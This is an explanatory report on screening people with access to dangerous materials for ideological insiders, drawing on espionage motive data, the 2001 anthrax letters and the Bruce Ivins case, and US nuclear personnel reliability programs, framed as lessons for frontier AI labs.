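# Ideological Insiders and Personnel Reliability Screening, from Biodefense and Nuclear Programs to Frontier AI Labs

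## Ideological insiders and the parts of a screening program

Personnel reliability screening checks people who work with dangerous materials or systems, both before they receive access and for as long as they keep it. Nuclear institutions use it, as do biodefense laboratories, which study dangerous pathogens to defend against them. In a formal personnel reliability program, officials certify people for sensitive duties, keep monitoring them and remove those they judge unreliable. These programs guard against insiders, people with authorized access to an organization's materials, systems or knowledge who could use that access to do harm. An ideological insider is motivated to cause harm mainly by a belief or cause, rather than by money, coercion or personal grievance.

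A frontier AI lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company that develops the most capable AI models. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model outside the company's control. Staff at such a lab, like staff at a nuclear site, need sensitive access to do their jobs. This raises the questions of whether screening could find ideological insiders among them, and how much it would hurt people it wrongly flags and limit staff's freedom to disagree with their employer.

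### Who counts as an insider, and why insiders do harm

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security, defines an insider in *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) as anyone with authorized access to nuclear material, facilities or sensitive information who could commit or assist a criminal or unauthorized act. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) long defined an insider more narrowly, as a person who exploited legitimate access or intended to. In May 2023 it widened the definition to anyone who has, or once had, authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them. It reserved "insider threat" for insiders who intend to cause harm or are likely to.

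Paul Martin, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, warns in RUSI's *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover* (2025) that careless use of the wider definition might leave staff thinking their employer trusts no one. Still, the wider definition fits screening, because a program has to examine everyone who has access, and most of them will never do harm.

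According to the IAEA, an insider's advantages over an outsider are access, authority and knowledge, and one of these may be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters who seldom enters a plant could still have the authority needed to issue a counterfeit delivery order. Insiders can also choose when to act, or steal material over a long period in amounts too small for instruments to detect.

The CIA sorted the motives of recruitable agents into money, ideology, coercion or compromise, and ego, a list that ASIS International's *All About MICE* explains for corporate security staff. The list describes people whom a handler could manage, so it has no separate category for the resentful employee who acts alone. The IAEA's list adds revenge. The four motives that matter most for screening are money, coercion, grievance and ideology. Money covers both greed and debt, and coercion means blackmail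 or threats. Grievance is resentment, usually over treatment at work, and ideology is commitment to a religious, political or moral cause.

The best-documented count of insiders' motives covers espionage. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, written for a US Defense Department research center, Herbig (2017) used public sources to code the motives of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses. The table gives the share of offenders for whom each motive was the only or main one, grouped by when they began offending.

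| Sole or main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation (the wish to please someone) | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Herbig's nearest category to ideology is "divided loyalties", which covers commitment to another country as well as to a cause such as Communism, so the share who acted for a cause is presumably smaller. Herbig attributes the rise after 1990 partly to easier foreign ties and to more people with such ties in sensitive jobs, and partly to her own broader selection of cases, which included leaks, economic espionage and export violations. The table is therefore weak evidence that ideology itself is a growing motive, but better evidence that it is not a rare one among people who betray a trust.

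Offenders often have mixed motives. Of the 67 who began after 1990, 45 had more than one. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who passed US military information to China, mainly wanted money, but Herbig also found that he was loyal to China and enjoyed the thrill of a double life. His source at the Pentagon, Gregg Bergersen, wanted money, Kuo's friendship and a partnership in a consulting firm, and believed that his documents were going to Taiwan. Herbig concedes that ranking such motives is subjective, especially because offenders tend to judge their past intentions generously once caught.

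Mixed motives complicate screening, though some cases are less mixed than others. In Herbig's data, 24 offenders acted from ideology or divided loyalties and sought no payment. An investigator who looks for debts or unexplained income may find nothing wrong with such a person. Motives also matter when interpreting past cases. The alleged motives of Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, were mainly personal and professional, so his case is more useful for understanding warning signs in general than for understanding ideology.

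### Belief, willingness and access

To do harm, an ideological insider must hold an extreme belief, be willing to act on it, and have the access to do so. In much of the research on terrorism after 2001, researchers too readily assumed that people with extreme beliefs were willing to act on them.

The psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, separate radical opinion from radical action by describing a pyramid for each. The opinion pyramid rises from people who do not care about a cause, through sympathizers and those who justify violence for it, to a few who feel a personal moral duty to take up violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and lawbreakers, to those who attack civilians. People can skip levels, and a high place on one pyramid does not imply a high place on the other. Some people join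 in violence for love, status or escape, with few or no radical ideas. McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) restate the distinction in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*.

McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. They base this on a rough comparison between poll results and the number of jihadist actors. About five percent of Muslims polled in the United States and Britain judged suicide bombing in defense of Islam at least sometimes justified, which projects to some 50,000 adults in each country, while jihadist actors numbered perhaps in the hundreds. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021), a review of 127 studies, also puts the share who turn to violence below one percent, but it draws on McCauley and Moskalenko's earlier work and so adds little independent evidence.

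It is unclear how well the figure applies to a sensitive workplace. Most people in a general population have no means of doing great harm, and McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few act. Their example is Humam al-Balawi, who wrote jihadist polemics online for months and did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan. An insider already has the means and can do harm without violence. A person who would never plant a bomb may find it much easier to justify copying a file. The share of extreme believers who act could therefore be higher among people with access than among the public, though polls of the public cannot show by how much.

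Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) tried to measure willingness directly in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*. They surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries about their readiness to use violence for an ideology and compared its 12 strongest known correlates. Three were consistently associated with that readiness: a habit of morally excusing violence, a rigid and obsessive commitment to the cause, and a sense that one's group suffers discrimination. Among 80 jailed jihadists in Spain, the first two associations held and the third was weaker. The study measured only the intentions people reported at a single point in time. Their answers could not affect their employment, whereas an applicant for a sensitive post has strong reason to answer differently.

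Screening can only partly address belief, willingness and access. Officials can learn something about a person's beliefs from public writing and acquaintances, but people can hide their beliefs, and most people with extreme beliefs are harmless. Willingness to act is hard to detect until someone starts to prepare. The institution controls only access, and it cannot withhold all access from people who need it for their work. The IAEA recommends dividing areas, duties and information so that no single insider is likely to have enough of them to complete a harmful act.

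### A screening program from start to finish

Programs have different rules, but most follow a similar sequence, assessing the position first and then the person. Assessors rate a position by how much harm its holder could do. NPSA's *Role Based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* defines the risk as the likelihood and impact of a harmful act. The IAEA says network administrators and people who handle nuclear material should undergo more frequent and thorough checks than human resources staff. The rating determines how many people the program examines and how closely.

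The next step is a check before access, for which the IAEA recommends confirming the applicant's identity, verifying education and work history, and assessing trustworthiness. To assess trustworthiness, investigators may draw on criminal, financial and medical records, references, social networks and the observations of colleagues, as far as national law allows. They look for money trouble, addiction, a desire for revenge, severe dissatisfaction and what the IAEA calls "adherence to an ideology of concern". The agency lists debts and wage cuts as examples of money trouble but gives no example of an ideology, so whoever applies the guidance has to make the hardest judgment. Martin points out in his RUSI commentary that the absence of adverse records does not prove past good behavior, let alone future trustworthiness.

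Adjudication is the decision to grant, refuse or withdraw access, based on the information collected. Adjudicators need to know which facts about a person predict harm, and the evidence on this is poor. Martin complains that some guides list behavioral warning signs based on little more than guesswork. Wolfowicz and colleagues found that most of the tools officials use to assess the risk of extremism don't weight their factors, because there is too little evidence of how much each factor matters. This can produce many false alarms. Their review found that age, education and similar background facts had the weakest links with radicalization, while psychological factors and those associated with ordinary crime had the strongest.

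A hiring decision can become outdated because people acquire debts, illnesses and convictions afterwards. Continuous evaluation means checks, monitoring and reporting that go on after access is granted. In practice, much of it consists of reviews at long intervals. Martin notes that British policy requires a formal review of the standard Security Clearance only after ten years, and that the highest level of clearance can last seven. He describes truly continuous evaluation as still largely an aspiration. Automated monitoring works best on clear breaches of the rules, such as an employee sending sensitive data out of the organization. It reveals little about people who work mostly away from a computer, and it has nothing to detect when an employee stays within the rules.

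The rest of a screening program depends on what people report. The *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* of the US Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, calls for laboratories to monitor staff through observation, self-reporting and peer reporting. Self-reporting means that employees disclose changes in their own circumstances that might affect their reliability. It can work for an illness or a divorce, where the employee may want help, but an ideological insider with a plan will not disclose it. Martin calls colleagues and managers "often the best (or only) detectors", provided they know what to look for and trust the reporting channel. The guidance therefore calls for laboratory leaders to protect people from retribution for reporting and to have a plan for false reports.

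An employer can remove a person from sensitive work without dismissing them. The IAEA suggests that an employer may reduce a person's access until a new assessment, and the Federal Select Agent Program provides for temporary or permanent denial of access. The program also lets people opt out of the most sensitive work, so someone under strain can step back without being accused of anything. When a person leaves, the employer cancels their badges and accounts and changes passwords and encryption keys. The person still keeps their knowledge, which is one reason NPSA's definition of an insider includes former staff. An appeal lets a person contest the decision to remove them, which could otherwise end their career because of a mistaken report or a misread record.

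### The ways a screen can fail

A screen's detection rate is the share of real insiders it flags. A false positive is a harmless person it flags as a risk. The base rate is the share of the screened group who are real insiders.

Officials who treat more behavior as suspicious will catch more of the real insiders but will also flag more harmless people. They cannot control the base rate, which is the share of people screened who are real insiders. Where that share is very small, most of the people flagged will be innocent even if the screen is fairly accurate. The base rate is also hard to know. Herbig's 209 offenders are people who came to public notice, and nobody can count those who never did. The detection rate is hard to establish for the same reason, since an institution that has found no insiders may have none or may have missed them.

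## The 2001 anthrax letters and the warnings about Bruce Ivins

US prosecutors concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. If they were right, the laboratory had missed a dangerous insider for two decades. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a panel made up mostly of psychiatrists found that his medical history should have kept him away from anthrax, and that the people who checked his background had never read his medical records.

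### The letters and the search for a suspect

The sender mailed the letters in two batches from a street mailbox near Princeton University in New Jersey. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the first batch, postmarked September 18, 2001, went to the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw and the New York Post. The second, postmarked October 9, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. An anthrax outbreak at American Media, a publisher in Florida, suggests that it also received a letter, though investigators never found one. Each recovered envelope held anthrax spores and a short note with the date of the September 11 attacks and the words "Death to America", "Death to Israel" and "Allah is great".

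At least 22 people caught anthrax, half by inhaling spores and half through the skin. Five of those who inhaled it died. They were two workers who handled mail at a Washington post office, a photo editor at American Media, a New York hospital worker, and a 94-year-old Connecticut woman. Another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. The Postal Service closed two large sorting centers, one for more than three years.

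At first the FBI and the Postal Inspection Service did not know whether a government, a terrorist group or a lone individual was responsible. They made preliminary inquiries into 1,040 people and investigated more than 400 of them in depth. Agents looked for people who had access to the Ames strain of anthrax used in the letters and the skill to produce it. They also weighed possible motives and allegations of wrongdoing.

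Some of the allegations concerned beliefs. An anonymous letter writer accused one foreign-born researcher of strong anti-American feelings. Someone reported a foreign-born microbiologist near Princeton for anti-American remarks, and agents examined a student with alleged ties to al-Qaeda's anthrax program. Investigators eventually excluded all three, as well as others suspected of acting for money or revenge. The reports about beliefs were therefore no worse a guide than the rest, but none led to anyone prosecutors later accused.

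### Steven Hatfill

The best-known suspect of those years was Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army institute from 1997 to 1999. Eight people gave the FBI his name in the first four months. The U.S. Department of Justice lists the reasons he looked suspicious. He had boasted to co-workers that he knew how to turn anthrax into a weapon, and he had commissioned a report on how well an anthrax letter would work. Two days before each mailing, he had refilled a prescription for Cipro, then the only approved drug for inhaled anthrax. When agents searched his apartment in June 2002, they found instructions for producing anthrax and a powder that simulates it.

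Much of this had an innocent explanation. Hatfill was taking Cipro partly for a stubborn sinus and bronchial infection. Biodefense specialists often planned for attacks by mail in their training exercises, so his reports and slides were ordinary work in his field. Investigators excluded him after genetic tests led them to a single flask of spores that the institute had stored in an area Hatfill could not enter. They did not have those results until 2007, more than four years after the public learned that he was under suspicion.

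Hatfill sued the Justice Department and the FBI for leaking confidential information about him. In June 2008 he received a settlement worth $4.6 million, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011).

If all eight people were reacting to the same boasts and the same odd interest in anthrax, their separate reports were not much stronger evidence than a single report. Hatfill was easy to suspect because he talked openly about the kind of attack everyone feared. A screening program that asks staff to report on their peers will receive similar reports, and its officials will have to decide how much weight to give them without a genetic test to settle the matter.

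### The case against Ivins

Ivins joined the Army institute in 1980 and became one of the country's leading anthrax researchers, working mainly on vaccines. He had created and looked after the flask that led investigators to clear Hatfill. They turned to the people who had access to it and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, ruled out everyone but Ivins. They found that he had spent long hours alone in the laboratory at night and on weekends just before each mailing. He had not kept such hours before, did not keep them afterwards, and could not explain them.

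Other evidence was less direct. The envelopes came from a batch sold at post offices in Maryland and Virginia, including the one near Ivins's home. The mailbox stood outside a building with an office of Kappa Kappa Gamma, a sorority he had been obsessed with since college. He had burgled two of its houses and often drove long distances to mail packages under false names.

Agents searched Ivins's home in November 2007. In March 2008, his wife found him unconscious after an apparent suicide attempt. On July 9, he told a therapy group that he planned to kill co-workers and others who had wronged him, and he was involuntarily committed to a hospital. He took an overdose later that month and died on July 29. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

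No court tested this conclusion. Ivins denied sending the letters, and the Associated Press (2011) reported that his lawyer and some colleagues still considered him an innocent man whom investigators had hounded to his death. Investigators conceded that their case was circumstantial. They had found no fingerprints on the envelopes, and the only human DNA came from an FBI technician.

The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review its laboratory work. In 2011 the council's committee found that the genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from Ivins's flask but did not prove it. Some mutations shared by the letters and the flask could have arisen separately, and the FBI had not rigorously examined that possibility. The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating the skill or time needed to make the powder, which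 might have taken from two days to several months. This weakened the prosecutors' claim that the mailer must have had significant technical skill, which they had used to narrow the list of suspects.

The committee asked for a fuller review of samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax program. Some tests had detected DNA from the Ames strain there, but nobody could grow anthrax from the samples, and the Associated Press noted that false positives are not unusual in such tests. The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt because the FBI had asked only about the science. The FBI replied that it had relied on the whole investigation. That is partly fair, but the flask led agents to concentrate on so few people that doubt about the flask evidence somewhat weakens the rest of the case.

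### What people knew about Ivins

In July 2009 Royce Lamberth, the chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, authorized the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel to study Ivins's mental health. Its task, quoted in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011), included finding lessons "useful in preventing future bioterrorism attacks". The panel's nine members were psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two officials of the American Red Cross, for which Ivins had volunteered. They read the FBI's files and hundreds of pages of sealed medical records, and published their report in March 2011.

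The earliest warning about Ivins came in the late 1970s, before the Army hired him, when he showed a dangerous side to a psychiatrist treating him. He left his psychiatric history off his medical forms but named the psychiatrist on disclosure forms, CBS News' *Panel: Anthrax vetting should have been tougher* reported. Background investigators never interviewed her or looked at her records. When she heard about the anthrax letters more than twenty years later, she immediately wondered whether Ivins had sent them, according to the Bend Bulletin.

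*Mar. 25, - Mar. 31, 2012 Discussions* (Lake, 2012), a thread on a blog about the case, reproduces many of the panel's findings, which describe failures at almost every step of the clearance process. Ivins left important facts out of his self-reports. The investigators who checked his medical background did not pursue inconsistencies in his answers, request the records available to them or interview anyone for clarification. Clinicians did not report significant things they knew, and nobody followed up when their replies were incomplete.

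The panel did not blame privacy law, because Ivins had signed several waivers that allowed his doctors to release his health information. Some of the doctors may have believed that the law still stopped them. Many of those who treated him before 2001 did not know that he held a security clearance, and would have advised against it if anyone had asked.

The psychiatrist who treated Ivins from 2000 to 2008, however, believed that he should have full access to anthrax, even after recommending that a hospital commit him because he was suicidal and homicidal.

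People outside medicine had also seen warning signs. In e-mails quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice, Ivins told a former co-worker in the summer of 2000 that he had paranoid, delusional thoughts he could not control, and that his psychiatrist and counselor now suspected a paranoid personality disorder. In March 2001 he told her that a previous therapist had wanted him put in jail. Investigators later recovered his e-mails from as far back as 1998 on the institute's own computers.

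A friend might understandably keep such messages to herself. Ivins was confiding in her and said he was getting help, and she had left the institute in 1999. Most of his other colleagues saw him as an awkward but harmless eccentric who juggled at parties and played the keyboard in church. They had no reason to know about the burglaries, and a criminal records check would not have revealed them because he had never been caught.

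Warnings also went unused after the attacks. In December 2001 investigators asked members of the American Society for Microbiology for tips. A woman who had known Ivins when both were young researchers in North Carolina responded. In early 2002 she told investigators that he had been obsessed with her for years and seemed unstable. Ivins admitted in 2008 that he had once stolen her laboratory notebooks. Agents had grown suspicious of him by 2004, but the FBI did not question any of his therapists or psychiatrists until July 2008. In his last months at the institute, colleagues saw him decline and noticed a black eye from a drunken fall. Many of them reported nothing, according to a passage of the panel's report in the thread that Lake hosted.

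The panel made 14 recommendations, most of which aimed to give medical information to the people who decide on access. It wanted institutions to require people to consent to the release of their complete medical records in order to keep their access. Reviewers would read all of these records when a person joined a reliability program. At each later review, they would read at least the previous five years of records and interview the clinician who supplied them to make sure nothing was missing. According to The Washington Times (2011), the panel also wanted background investigators to learn to recognize signs of mental illness and investigate them thoroughly.

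The panel also addressed the role of the psychiatrist who had supported Ivins's access. It advised officials to treat the opinion of a person's own clinician as important but never decisive. A clinician who had no connection to the person and was trained in such assessments would judge fitness for duty.

### Whether screening could have prevented the attacks

News reports drew a simple conclusion, as in Ryan (2011), headlined *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable*. The panel's longer argument was that if investigators had read Ivins's records, they would have learned of a history that disqualified him from a Secret clearance. Without the clearance, it reasoned, he could not have worked with anthrax and so could not have sent the letters.

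The first step is the best supported. Ivins had named his psychiatrist and signed waivers, so an investigator needed only to contact her. The Army institute has not publicly disputed this. Its spokeswoman declined to comment, citing medical privacy and lawsuits against the Army by victims and their families.

It is less certain that officials in 1980 would have turned Ivins away. The panel read about thirty years of records and knew the FBI believed he had mailed the letters. An official in 1980 would have seen perhaps two years of notes on a promising young scientist with no criminal record. The panel also studied only Ivins. To judge whether a history like his justifies refusing someone, it would have needed to compare him with employees who had similar histories and never harmed anyone. If there were many of them, a rule strict enough to exclude Ivins would have excluded them too.

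A check shortly before the attacks might also have failed because the psychiatrist treating Ivins in 2001 would probably have told any investigator who called that Ivins could safely work with anthrax. More information would have helped only if someone had been willing to overrule that opinion.

The last step depends on Ivins's guilt, which the panel accepted. Its chairman, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, was a longtime FBI consultant who had advised the bureau during the investigation. The FBI supplied the case files and paid $38,000 of the members' expenses, though they volunteered their time. Saathoff said no government agency had reviewed or altered the report before the panel finished it. The panel described its members as impartial and pointed out that none had treated or known Ivins.

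In The Hospitalist's *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic*, forensic psychiatrist Annette Hanson objected that the panel had declared Ivins guilty, partly by inference from his psychology, though no court had convicted him. She argued that profiles of bioterrorists are especially unreliable because there have been so few bioterrorists to study. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) states that the panel neither used nor tried to derive such a profile, and that no member believed one existed.

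This does not fully answer Hanson. According to NPR's *Report Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011), the panel thought that Ivins's psychiatric history offered "considerable additional circumstantial evidence" of his guilt. This risks circular reasoning, because his history makes it easier to believe that he sent the letters, and believing that he sent them makes his history look more alarming than it would have in 1980.

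If Ivins was innocent, a stricter check would have removed one of the institute's best anthrax researchers, and someone else would still have mailed the letters. Whether or not he was guilty, the Army can be criticized for letting him work with anthrax for decades without reading medical records that it had his permission to read. That was a serious failure, but it does not show that a better check would have saved five lives. The United States has since tightened its rules for such laboratories.

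The panel also believed that only Ivins's involuntary commitment in 2008 had stopped him from carrying out a mass shooting (Reynolds, 2011, *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*). This claim does not depend on who sent the letters. Ivins had made specific threats in front of therapists, and agents who searched his home that July found body armor and hundreds of rounds of ammunition. The warning worked in this case because he announced a plan to people who acted on it.

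### How far the alleged motives were ideological

Prosecutors traced Ivins's main motive to his work. He had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than twenty years, and by the summer of 2001 that work was in trouble. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the vaccine kept failing its potency tests, and critics blamed it for Gulf War Syndrome, the illnesses reported by veterans of the 1991 war. Managers were considering moving Ivins to another disease, and one remembered him protesting, "I am an anthrax researcher! This is what I do." Within a few months of the letters, regulators had approved the vaccine and his career had recovered.

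The panel gave a longer list of motives. It thought Ivins wanted revenge on a range of imagined enemies, including the news media, and wanted to feel important, rescue his research and redeem himself professionally. It also named loss. Prosecutors similarly believed he felt abandoned after one close colleague left the institute and another began looking for work elsewhere.

Revenge is a form of grievance, and the wish to feel important is what the CIA's list of motives calls ego. Neither is a commitment to a cause. The wish to save the threatened vaccine comes closer to one. A scientist might sincerely believe that the country was dangerously unprepared for anthrax, and release some to make the government act. Such a person would be an ideological insider, and might feel no resentment. But the evidence that prosecutors offer for this motive concerns Ivins's job, his pride in his work and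 his anger at critics. He may also have been concerned about public safety, but there is little reason to think that was his main motive.

The most openly ideological thing in the case was the note with its Islamist slogans. If prosecutors are right, it was a disguise.

### What carries over to a composed believer

Much of what the panel recommended would work only on someone whose medical treatment reveals the danger. Ivins had a long psychiatric history, took antipsychotic drugs and told therapists about his violent thoughts. But someone who has calmly concluded that a cause justifies great harm, and who has no illness or history of misconduct, could have a complete medical file with no warning signs in it. An independent clinician would probably find this person fit for duty. They would probably also pass a drug test, which the institute did not routinely give to civilian staff like Ivins.

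Access to medical records also has a drawback, because employees who know that their employer will read a therapist's notes may avoid therapy or say less when they go. That would make even people like Ivins harder to catch, since he revealed the most in treatment.

Some of the failures would matter whatever the insider's motive. Investigators accepted incomplete forms and did not call the people named on them. An ideological insider might also leave something out, such as membership in a violent group, and a former colleague or flatmate might mention it if an investigator called. Calls help only when someone else knows and is willing to talk, and an ideological insider may have told nobody, whereas Ivins had doctors who knew part of the truth.

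Familiarity can also lead people to misjudge an insider, whether or not he is ill. Ivins's psychiatrist supported his access, and some longtime colleagues still defended him after his death. They may have been right about the letters, but they had not known about his burglaries or his stalking. Ronald Schouten, a psychiatrist on the panel, told The Washington Times that the panel was impressed by Ivins's capacity to "wall-off" parts of his life. If a man with severe symptoms could seem harmless at work for 27 years, a healthy person with a secret conviction should find it easier. Managers may be just as reluctant to doubt a friendly and talented researcher who holds extreme views. The panel's advice to use evaluators who have no relationship with the person would help in both cases, though they would still need evidence to evaluate.

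The most transferable lessons concern what Ivins was able to do in the laboratory. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he could work there alone at night, and investigators established how unusual his hours were only long after the letters had arrived. They also found that he had not recorded 14 withdrawals made from the flask before the mailings. A supervisor could have asked about the hours or the missing entries without knowing anything about his mental state or beliefs. Many scientists work late and keep untidy records, so most such questions would have had innocent answers.

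Ivins had also sent spores from the same flask to a commercial laboratory in the Midwest, where nobody worked alone. Staff worked side by side during the day, and two employees were present on each of the only four nights when anyone stayed late. In effect, the laboratory followed a two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to be present for a sensitive act. This was one of the main reasons investigators could rule out all 42 people who had entered the laboratory.

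## How nuclear reliability programs certify and remove people

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) requires a medical reviewer to read people's health records before they can work with nuclear weapons, a step that investigators skipped with Ivins. The program covered almost 120,000 people in 1975. The Pentagon has counted how many people it removed from the program and why, and those figures are better evidence of what such screening finds than any single case.

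### Posts, records and the interview

The Department of Defense sets out the rules in its manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), which it amended in May 2022. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) presents the same rules as still in effect.

The military first classifies the job. People in "critical" posts, such as missile crews, bomber pilots and submarine commanders, can help launch a weapon, control its codes, or use their access and technical knowledge to tamper with it unnoticed. People in "controlled" posts, such as crane operators and convoy escorts, have access without that knowledge or guard the weapons. Clerks and cooks at the same base need no certification. Officials review the list of posts every year and must keep it as short as the mission allows.

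A certifying official decides whether each candidate is reliable. The official is usually a commander who runs the nuclear operation and sees the staff often enough to judge them. The official first confirms that the candidate has a security clearance, Top Secret for a critical post and at least Secret for a controlled one. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42* also requires candidates to be US citizens. If an investigation is unfinished, the official can grant interim certification, but two people with interim certification may not form a two-person team.

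A clinician trained for the program then reads the candidate's medical, dental and mental health records. The military can open a service member's records without permission, but civilians and contractors have to authorize access to theirs. The clinician evaluates the candidate directly only if the records are inadequate.

Abrams (1986), a physician at Stanford University, argued in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* that this was too little. He wanted a doctor to examine every candidate and the military to use standardized psychological tests. The current manual requires neither. It does address two of his other complaints, that doctors often knew little about the job a candidate would do and that psychiatric clinics kept separate files. The department now trains medical staff in the purpose of the program and treats mental health notes as part of the health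 record.

The certifying official also reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person, explaining the standards and the duty to report their own and colleagues' problems. The candidate must take drug tests. To qualify, a person must be dependable, emotionally stable and technically capable, have a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", and be loyal to the United States. The manual lists facts that count for and against a candidate but gives them no weights, so the official must make "an overall common sense judgment".

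The decision falls to someone who knows the work and will see the person again, but who also needs the post filled. Abrams describes an Air Force major who in 1969 let three men keep guarding nuclear weapons after learning that they had dangerous psychiatric problems. The major testified that he was short of staff.

### Observation, suspension and decertification

After certification, the official must observe each person's behavior and performance often, on and off duty. Everyone in the program has to report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. They also agree to let officials see police, employment and credit records. If the official rarely sees someone, such as a reservist with a civilian job, the manual suggests substitutes, including another interview, another drug test, a credit check or a call to the civilian employer.

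An official who has doubts about a person's reliability can suspend them from nuclear duties for up to three months and extend the suspension to a year. Suspected suicidal behavior always leads to suspension until a mental health assessment, and an alcohol-related incident leads to at least a suspension. Short-term stress or a course of medication can also be grounds for suspension. Someone who has been sexually assaulted can have the clinician recommend a suspension without telling the commander the reason.

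For decertification, which is more serious, the certifying official must give the person written reasons within 15 working days. A more senior reviewing official then has 15 working days to decide whether to approve the removal. An approved decertification stays on the person's permanent record. The head of the military service or agency can reinstate someone once the problem has ended. A person removed for alcohol use disorder, for example, must complete treatment and a year of aftercare before applying for reinstatement.

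The certifying official must remove a person for drug dealing, a severe substance use disorder, the loss of a clearance, or any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks. The official's own "loss of confidence" in the person also requires removal, so an official can remove someone without proving any particular misconduct. The second official's review guards against misuse of this power, though both officials may belong to the same chain of command.

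The basic sequence has changed little since Abrams described it in the 1980s, and the largest change is a longer list of warning signs. Officials then had six grounds for removal: drugs, alcohol, negligence, convictions or contempt for authority, unreliable traits, and poor attitude. The current manual also covers debts and unexplained wealth, security violations, misuse of computer systems, and sexual harassment. Someone who sells secrets or copies files is more likely to fall under these new categories than the old ones.

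Recent revisions have mostly concerned administration. The 2015 manual replaced the Department of Defense's *DoD 5210.42-R* (2006). The Department of the Navy's *SECNAVINST 5510.35C* (2016) ended temporary decertification and changed the timetable for suspensions. The Air Force rewrote its own manual after an internal study in 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked*. The study found that the program covered 12,000 airmen and required nearly 38,000 hours of administrative work at bases, or about three hours for each airman. The stated aim of a later revision, the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, was to help certifying officials decide more efficiently.

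### Energy Department sites and civilian power plants

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for building and maintaining US nuclear weapons, screens its staff and contractors through the Human Reliability Program (HRP). The HRP, which the department created by merging two earlier programs, covers people with access to nuclear explosive devices and to certain nuclear materials and facilities.

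The HRP has a stricter timetable than the military program. Federal regulations in the eCFR require each person to pass four reviews before certification and again every year. A supervisor reviews the person's conduct, a clinician does a medical assessment, and a manager weighs the results along with drug and alcohol tests. A security specialist then reviews the person's security file. Everyone takes random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months, and people in some posts must also pass a counterintelligence evaluation. In 1986, Abrams had urged the military to adopt regular reviews like these because it had none.

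The two programs also differ on past drug use. The Energy Department requires five years without hallucinogens and no flashbacks from earlier use, while the military permanently excludes anyone who has ever taken a drug that could cause flashbacks. This suggests that at least one rule is based more on caution than on evidence about who becomes dangerous.

An older version of the HRP rule, which Chan Robles reproduces, explicitly required a psychological test and a semi-structured interview, in which the clinician covers set topics but can follow up on the answers. The current list of requirements mentions only the broader medical assessment. *Human Reliability Program* (2018), a set of Department of Energy amendments, also clarified the procedures and burden of proof in hearings on whether a person should keep certification.

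Civilian power plants have no weapons, but a worker could still cause an accident or sabotage the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fitness for Duty Programs* requires drug and alcohol testing, training and behavioral observation, in which supervisors and colleagues watch for signs that someone is unfit to work. A separate rule on access to the plants, 10 CFR 73.56, adds a psychological assessment. Many of these measures are as useful for safety as for security, since a drunk operator can damage a reactor without meaning to.

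### Who loses certification

The fullest public figures come from Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, who used the Pentagon's annual reports. Between 1975 and 1990, the military decertified 66,133 people, or about 4 percent of those in the program each year. (Abrams gives a total of 66,503, but his yearly figures and his list of reasons both add up to the lower number.)

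| Reason for decertification, 1975–1990 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court-martial, convictions or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

Drugs and alcohol accounted for two in five removals. Removals for health reasons are harder to count because the traits category combines mental and physical conditions with aspects of character. Most of the remaining removals concerned conduct or attitude at work.

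The number of people in the program fell to 66,510 by 1990, as the military cut its stockpile and replaced some guards with automated systems. The share who lost certification also fell, from between 4 and 5 percent a year before 1984 to about 3 percent. Abrams attributes this second decline mainly to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981, and he found no evidence that supervisors had become less strict. Removals for drugs fell sharply after the policy began, while removals for alcohol rose.

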